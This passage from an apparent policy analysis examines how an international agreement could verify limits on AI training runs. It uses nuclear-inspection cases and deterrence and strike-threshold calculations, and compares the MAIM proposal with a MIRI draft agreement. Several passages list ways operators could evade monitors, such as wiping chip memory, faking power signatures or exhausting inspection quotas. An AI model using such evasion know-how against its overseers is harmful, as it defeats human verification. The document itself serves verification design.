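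2. Ask the operator. A useful answer is one that the verifier can check, such as which job ran, on which chips and from when. The question also warns a guilty operator, who may stop the run. If the rhythm disappears an hour after the question arrives, that is evidence too, though an innocent job may simply have finished.
3. Compare other evidence. The verifier looks at the day's total energy use, the register of chips, traffic between sites and recent satellite images. It gives most weight to sources that the suspected innocent cause would not affect.
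4. Move a meter closer. The verifier measures the load behind the site's batteries and in several racks. This shows how many chips share the rhythm, which helps to estimate the size of the run, but it doesn't prove that the run is training.
5. Sample the work. The verifier picks records from the hours in question, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the calculations. This is the earliest step that can show directly whether the declared work really ran. If the first sample contains errors, the verifier can draw a second, as IAEA inspectors do.
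6. Inspect. Inspectors visit the site, check serial numbers and cables, read the hashes stored on the chips and look for tampering. Under nuclear safeguards, the notice for a routine inspection is at least 24 hours where a plant handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week elsewhere. States that have accepted the agency's additional protocol can get as little as two hours' notice when inspectors are already on a site and ask to see another part of it.

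The operator's conduct is also evidence. In nuclear safeguards, Carlson treats a refusal to cooperate as sufficient grounds for a finding, even if the agency never learns what the state was doing. He makes an exception for a state that has a good reason to keep inspectors out temporarily, such as a major safety problem, and tries in good faith to satisfy them some other way. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because otherwise an operator could block the fifth and sixth steps and leave the verifier with only an alarm.

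### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The last step can take a long time when nobody has agreed on access in advance, as it did with a suspected site in North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea had frozen its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had detected a huge underground complex and believed it was the centre of a revived weapons programme, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998). The site was at Kumchang-ri, also written Kumchang-ni.

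The evidence came from outside the site. Satellites had photographed the digging, and FAS's *Kumchangni* lists South Korean reports of a high-voltage line, an artificial lake and a large guard force. The excavation was big enough for a reactor. This evidence fitted a secret nuclear plant, but also other military projects. North Korea said the site concerned national security and was not nuclear.

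The United States needed four rounds of talks to get access to the site. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that North Korea first asked for $300 million. In March 1999 it settled for a project to grow more potatoes, while the United States continued to send food aid that it described as purely humanitarian. In the meantime, the Agreed Framework had nearly lost its American funding because of suspicion about the site.

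Fourteen Americans arrived in May 1999, nine months after the newspaper report. They measured and filmed the tunnels, which were empty and mostly bare rock, and found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. In June the State Department concluded that the site did not "at present" violate the Agreed Framework, in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Its experts judged the tunnels unsuitable for a plutonium reactor but thought North Korea could adapt them for nuclear use with substantial changes.

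Sceptics asked whether North Korea had moved equipment out before the visit, since satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site. The State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage for installing such equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The deal also allowed return visits, and a second team found the site unchanged in May 2000.

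A reactor is hard to remove and leaves traces, so an inspection nine months later could still resolve many questions about it. An AI operator, however, can stop a training run and clear the chips' memory in minutes. Inspectors who arrived nine months later would find ordinary servers doing permitted work and would have to rely on records made during the run.

### How much time the verifier has

Nuclear inspectors plan around the time a state would need to turn its material into bomb components. The IAEA puts this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for natural or low-enriched uranium. The corresponding figure for AI is the time a site needs to reach the limit on a training run, which depends on how many chips the site has and how high the limit is.

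At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a million H100s perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP a second. They reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.9 days and 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes.

| H100-equivalents in the run | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |

Suppose the operator has a day to answer questions, inspectors give a day's notice, and the sampling and inspection take three days. Including the time needed for the alarm itself, the follow-up takes five or six days. It can finish before a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips ends, or one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but it is too slow for 10^26 FLOP on a million chips or 10^24 FLOP on 10,000. An investigation as slow as the one at Kumchang-ri would only just finish before 10,000 chips reached 10^26 FLOP.

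A site with a million chips would reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 42 minutes. It would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level above which a run needs approval, in 25 seconds. In a single five-minute window it would perform 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, already more than the draft allows for post-training. If the test restarts daily, the detector might take 1.4 hours to flag an undisguised run, twice as long as the run itself. Restarting the test every six hours would cut the delay to less than half an hour, but could produce up to one false alarm per site every 250 days. A disguised run could take longer to flag.

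Where follow-up can't finish in time, the verifier has to do much of the work before any alarm:

- Meters are already in the racks, and the verifier has already recorded what the site's permitted work looks like.
- Inspectors live near the largest sites and have a standing right to enter, so nobody has to negotiate access during a crisis.
- The chips or the network devices hash their records continuously, so the verifier can still check a run after it has ended.
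- The operator has agreed to pause the suspected chips automatically when an alarm sounds, without admitting anything.

The pause is the only one of these measures that can stop a run within minutes, but it is also the most expensive for an innocent operator. At the rental prices used earlier, stopping a million H100s for a day would cost between $36 million and $72 million. If the test restarts every six hours and each false alarm leads to a one-day pause, the site loses about 0.4% of its working time. That might be acceptable, but the loss would be far greater at a site whose permitted work regularly resembles training. Such a site would need a different test or a declaration that covers that work.

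A bandwidth cap between pods would also give inspectors more time to respond. If they divide a million chips into 100 pods, a conventional run confined to one pod needs 2.9 days to reach 10^24 FLOP instead of 42 minutes. That is enough time to question the operator and send inspectors who are already nearby, although low-communication training would weaken this protection.

If the investigation ends after the limit has been crossed, the verifier can still establish the breach and demand that the operator delete the new weights. The verifier would then have to check whether anyone had already copied them. A copy of a 70-billion-weight model is a 140-gigabyte file that fits on an ordinary portable drive, so the agreement should require the operator to seal the site's storage and outgoing connections as soon as the alarm sounds.

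## How false positives affect an agreement backed by force

Only governments can act on a verifier's report of a breach. Proposals for controlling AI include responses as severe as air strikes, so a false positive could lead one nuclear power to attack another over a data center that was running permitted inference.

### Two designs for enforcement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that can work without a treaty. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project. The responses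 escalate from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers to wider hostilities.

Each government judges the evidence for itself. A state can expect sabotage if any rival believes the state's project poses an unacceptable risk, and Hendrycks and colleagues set no standard of proof. They recognise the danger of hitting data centers that only serve consumers. To reduce it, they suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was creating a dangerous new model.

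Under the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects another of a violation must notify it. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If that does not settle the matter, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can investigate. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

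A government can also act without waiting for the Council if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The action has to be necessary and proportionate, and sanctions and other peaceful measures have to come first except in emergencies. The acting government publishes its reasons and its conditions for stopping. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

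| | MAIM | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for force | A project that a rival considers an unacceptable risk | A breach aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence |
| Who judges the evidence | Each rival government | The Executive Council, or the acting government with a later review |
| Standard of evidence | None stated | "Credible evidence" |
| Time for the suspect to explain | None guaranteed | Five days in a dispute, but none guaranteed before a Protective Action |

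The draft does not define "credible evidence", and governments might struggle to agree on a definition. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting where military planners argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as unambiguous warning of a war and got no closer to an answer.

Under the Council's rules, a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site) needs consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The accuser would then have to rely on its own judgment. In a dispute between the two countries over a hidden site, the draft could therefore work much like MAIM.

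### When the threat of punishment deters cheating

Suppose a government decides once a year whether to break an agreement.

- G is what it gains by cheating.
- P is what a punishment costs it.
- d is the chance that others punish it if it cheats.
- f is the chance that others punish it if it complies.

On average, cheating brings G − dP, while complying costs fP. The government does better by complying only when:

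G < (d − f) × P

Raising the chance of punishing a compliant government (f) by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as lowering the chance of punishing a cheating one (d) by one point. If cheating is worth 100 units and d is 90%, a punishment of 118 units is enough to deter it when f is 5%, but the punishment must exceed 250 units when f is 50%. When f reaches 90%, no punishment deters cheating, because the government is equally likely to be punished whether or not it cheats.

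These are chances of punishment after any investigation, not a detector's false-alarm rate. A test that restarts daily at 500 compliant sites could raise up to 183 false alarms a year, by the calculation in the previous section. If other states punished a country with 500 sites for a single alarm, f would be close to 100%.

Heavier punishment can't make up for poor evidence indefinitely. A compliant government loses fP a year on average, and it will leave the agreement if that exceeds B, the yearly value of membership. The punishment must therefore be greater than G/(d − f) and less than B/f, which is possible only when:

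f < d × B / (B + G)

With a d of 90%, f must stay below about 8% if cheating is worth ten times as much as membership, and below 0.9% if it is worth 100 times as much.

MAIM's basic threat is weaker than a punishment, because sabotage may do no harm beyond stopping the project. Suppose the project costs k, and d is now the chance that sabotage stops it. A state gains by cheating whenever (1 − d) × G is greater than k. If success is worth 100 times what the project costs, sabotage must work more than 99% of the time to deter cheating. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a related objection, quoted in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argue that a state that gives up its project voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

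### When a strike looks worthwhile

The government that suspects a breach has its own calculation to make. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, C the cost of striking an innocent site and L the loss from leaving a guilty one alone. Striking costs (1 − p) × C on average, and waiting costs p × L. Striking looks better when:

p > C / (C + L)

| Loss from wrongly waiting, compared with wrongly striking | Probability of guilt at which a strike looks worthwhile | Innocent sites hit for each guilty one, at that probability |
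|---|---:|---:|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times as large | 9% | 10 |
| 100 times as large | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A government that fears extinction or conquest may well think that L is 100 times C. If one site in 500 is cheating, a single five-minute alarm is right 5% of the time. That would seem to be enough for this government to justify a strike, although 19 out of 20 such strikes would hit innocent sites. If it believed that one site in 50 was cheating, a strike would seem justified even without an alarm.

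A negative test might not reassure the government either. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a site is cheating, and its detector catches half of all cheating sites and wrongly flags 1% of compliant ones. If the detector doesn't flag the site, the probability of cheating falls only to 5.3%, still more than five times the 1% threshold for a strike. The detector would have to catch more than 91% of cheating sites for a negative result to bring the probability below 1%.

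High stakes and weak evidence are dangerous together because high stakes lower the threshold for using force to a few percent probability of guilt or less, and weak evidence cannot bring an innocent site's probability below that. With strong evidence, the exact threshold matters much less, because most innocent sites end up far below it and most guilty ones far above.

### How realistic these calculations are

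The calculation applies only if a strike prevents the whole loss, L. If a strike prevents only a share s of that loss, and does harm C whether or not the target is guilty, the threshold becomes C/(s × L). For example, if L is 100 times C and a strike prevents a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises from about 1% to 10%.

s is probably low. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers can return to an earlier saved copy of a model, and they may have spread their chips over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players slowed each other's projects but never halted them.

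Retaliation could also make C far larger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war, C might be as large as L, which would put the threshold at 50%.

The size of L is also disputed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why a government might think L is enormous. In a nuclear stand-off, a government that waits is fairly safe because it can still retaliate. In the paper's model of a race to human-level AI, the side that comes second has no such protection, and both sides suffer if the winner loses control of its system. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that coming second would be disastrous, because progress might be gradual, the losing side might steal the winning model,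 and hardened nuclear weapons might still deter an attack.

Governments would also have to estimate p, and nobody has a reliable way to do it. Friedman (2019) observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgments in international politics also tend to be the most subjective. A government can't reliably tell a 0.5% chance of guilt from a 2% chance, though a 1% threshold falls between them.

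The deterrence model has weaknesses. It treats a state as one decision-maker weighing gains against costs, but private companies drive much AI development, and leaders in a crisis may accept unusual risks. It also treats G as fixed, but a false accusation against one state can increase another's temptation to cheat, because a government that thinks its rival is already cheating will do the same to avoid falling behind.

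### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had agreed in September 2002 to readmit UN inspectors after nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. The United States demanded incontrovertible evidence that Iraq had disarmed, and attacked when it didn't get it. It later became clear that Iraq had no such weapons and no consistent programmes to make them.

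Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain how a rational government could make this mistake. A state may build weapons in secret and reveal them only when it is too late for anyone to stop it. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. In the two-period version of their model, Debs and Monteiro call detection sufficiently informative when:

(1 − q) × E ≤ k

- E is the shift in power that the state would gain from the weapons.
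- k is the cost of building them.
- q is the chance that the adversary detects the programme.

When this condition holds, a secret programme isn't worth its cost. If the weapons are worth ten times what they cost, q must be at least 90%. The condition has the same form as the one for sabotage above, and it contains no false-alarm rate because the problem is evidence the adversary might have missed. A government that often fails to detect weapons programmes can't treat a lack of evidence as proof of innocence.

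Peace also holds in the model if the shift in power is smaller than the cost of a preventive war. That helps explain why the United States attacked Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons programme, but not North Korea, which had one. The United States expected to defeat Iraq at relatively low cost, whereas North Korea could inflict heavy damage on American allies with conventional weapons. In the strike-threshold model, the low C for Iraq made a false positive likely, while the high C for North Korea protected a real violator.

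The attacks of September 2001 also changed the American calculation. In a summary for the blog The Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro connect the invasion with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government should treat an unlikely but disastrous event as if it were certain. The model gives a threshold of 1% when L is 100 times C.

The political scientist David Lake blames bias and self-delusion instead. He argues that the US government did not seek the best information about the cost of a war and ignored evidence that Iraq's programmes had ended, while Saddam misjudged American resolve. Debs and Monteiro concede that their theory can't explain why the Bush administration considered Iraqi weapons so dangerous. Lake, replying on The Duck of Minerva, still called their model an important addition to the theory of war. The two explanations are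 compatible, and a verifier would have to plan for the possibility that a government might attack either because the evidence leaves some doubt or because it disregards good evidence.

Saddam made matters worse by refusing to acknowledge that he had dismantled his nuclear programme, possibly because he wanted to keep Iran, Israel and his opponents at home unsure. A government might similarly want its rivals to overestimate its AI. But even an open government would find it hard to prove that it had no secret training run. If a power meter raises an alarm, an innocent operator needs some way to show that its work was permitted, such as letting the verifier repeat the recorded work.

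### How mistakes could undo an agreement

A government that is attacked by mistake knows that it had not broken the agreement, so it is likely to see the attack as aggression. The MIRI draft forbids retaliation only against actions that meet its requirements, and the victim would say that the attack did not meet them. The Council might agree when it later reviewed the attack, but the damage would already have been done.

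Fear of a mistaken attack could lead a state to launch one. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike if it believes a breakthrough is near, and so has a reason to strike first. Covert sabotage is another source of error. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. Conversely, an operator who fears sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary hardware fault.

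States may also hide or harden their data centers. Hardening reduces the damage from a mistaken strike, but it protects a real violator equally well and looks suspicious. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to harden data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They estimate that a large underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. States could respond to the threat of attack more cheaply with smaller, scattered sites, which would also be harder for a verifier to monitor.

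Other governments may leave the agreement. The condition on B shows that even an honest member has reason to leave if false accusations harm it more than the agreement benefits it. Once it leaves, inspectors lose access to its sites, and its rivals become less certain of what it is doing.

If false alarms are frequent, officials may stop responding to them. If they follow up only one alarm in ten, chosen at random, both d and f fall by a factor of ten, so deterrence requires a punishment ten times as large. The MIRI draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each member's territory. If all 500 sites in the earlier example were in one country, 20 inspections would cover about a ninth of the 183 possible false alarms.

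Countries and operators could cause false positives deliberately. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight might plant signs of a prohibited run. An operator might set off harmless alarms until officials began to ignore them, or use up the year's inspections by drawing inspectors to empty buildings. Arnold expects governments to spread disinformation that understates their progress. Power readings are especially easy to fake, since simulated detectors flagged several programs that only imitated the power pattern of training.

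### The argument over MAIM

Most published criticism concerns whether rivals could monitor each other well enough to use MAIM safely. Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. A government could also make the opposite mistake and miss a powerful new model design. Progress might also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the spying needed to monitor a rival can also be used to steal its technology.

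Abecassis focuses on the red line, the activity that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which anyone could respond, and that a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. He also finds the case for inspections circular, because MAIM relies on threats to get inspectors access, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish an activity it needs inspectors to detect. He would set the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, where monitoring is easier.

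Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Both sides can recognise a nuclear launch, see who is responsible, and expect retaliation to succeed. AI development crosses no line as obvious as a launch, and sabotage may fail or be hard to trace. They describe an alternative in which the United States hardens and conceals its projects and threatens massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

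Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, governments would still spy on one another and consider sabotage, but with less idea of what might provoke an attack. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If acting then proved too late, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider margins.

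They are probably right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise finds that the risk of escalation rises both under a deterrence regime and in a race. But the power-grid example is less convincing for hidden training. Everyone would notice a grid failure, so only the response would be uncertain, whereas governments may also disagree about whether a suspected training run happened at all.

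Hendrycks and Khoja also think that if a state hardens its projects, rejects transparency and ignores milder responses, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of hostile intent. But an innocent developer may harden its sites against thieves or a mistaken attack, and may refuse inspectors to protect military secrets. Such behaviour can justify closer scrutiny, but it is weak evidence of a prohibited run.

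Both sides see a place for earlier red lines and better monitoring. They differ mainly on what would persuade governments to accept inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be slow to adopt verification without the pressure of deterrence, while Abecassis doubts that threats can work until monitoring is in place. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better hardware and algorithms will make a deterrence regime temporary.

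### Remedies and the risk of missing a breach

Requiring more evidence before anyone uses force reduces mistaken strikes but lets more violators escape. Suppose one of 500 sites is cheating, and a detector flags 90% of cheating sites and 5% of compliant ones. A government could strike after one alarm, or wait until a second, independent detector of the same quality also flags the site. The table gives expected losses in multiples of C, the loss from one mistaken strike.

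| Evidence required | Mistaken strikes | Chance of missing the cheat | Expected loss if L = 100C | Expected loss if L = 1,000C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One alarm | 25 | 10% | 35 | 125 |
| Two independent alarms | 1.2 | 19% | 20 | 191 |

The stricter rule is better if a missed breach is 100 times as bad as a mistaken strike, and worse if it is 1,000 times as bad. It hardly weakens deterrence here, lowering d − f only from 85% to 81%. With detectors that catch just half of all cheats, it would lower d − f from 45% to 25%. A high standard of proof therefore preserves deterrence only if the detectors are good.

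A reversible measure avoids much of this dilemma. Suppose the operator can stop the run by pausing the suspected chips while inspectors investigate, and the pause does harm equal to C/1,000. If L is 100 times C, pausing is better than both striking and waiting whenever the probability of guilt is between 0.001% and 99.9%. The draft's demand that a violator surrender its chips is also partly reversible, because the coalition can return them. Neither measure works at a site nobody has found, or against a government that refuses. A refusal would at least add to the evidence from the original alarm.

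Governments could also graduate their responses, beginning with questions and inspections, moving on to sanctions, and reserving force for cases where the evidence is strong and the danger is imminent. A violator may tolerate the early steps and keep training, so each step needs a deadline. Covert sabotage is near the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder, but it fits poorly in this sequence because an innocent operator can't answer an accusation it hasn't heard.

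Sharing evidence makes it harder for one government to act on an error that no one else has checked. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort but would also receive everything the coalition's technical body collects, so they could argue about the same readings. Intelligence agencies would still hesitate to reveal their sources, and a suspect that learns what its accuser knows may hide what the accuser hasn't found. A panel of outside experts would reduce this problem by reviewing the secret evidence and publishing only its conclusion, but it would need time to reach one.

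A limit set well below the dangerous level can provide that time. Suppose an agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, but models become dangerous only above 10^26. A run on 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in seven hours and reach the dangerous level in 29 days, which leaves time for the five or six days of follow-up described earlier. A million chips would reach it in only 2.9 days, so the largest sites would still need an automatic pause. With this margin, a run slightly over the limit also doesn't justify an attack, because L is still small.

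The dangerous level is a guess, however, and it falls as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly rate given earlier, a hundredfold margin would be gone in a little over four years. A lower limit also covers smaller sites, which are more numerous and harder to find, so it leads to more alarms.

Governments could also try to reduce the harm from a breach they miss. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing to withstand new AI-enabled military capabilities, whatever the pace of progress. If such preparations cut L from 100 times C to ten times, the strike threshold would rise from 1% to 9%. Scher and colleagues doubt that any defence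 would be enough against superintelligence, and a government that agreed would have little reason to raise its threshold.
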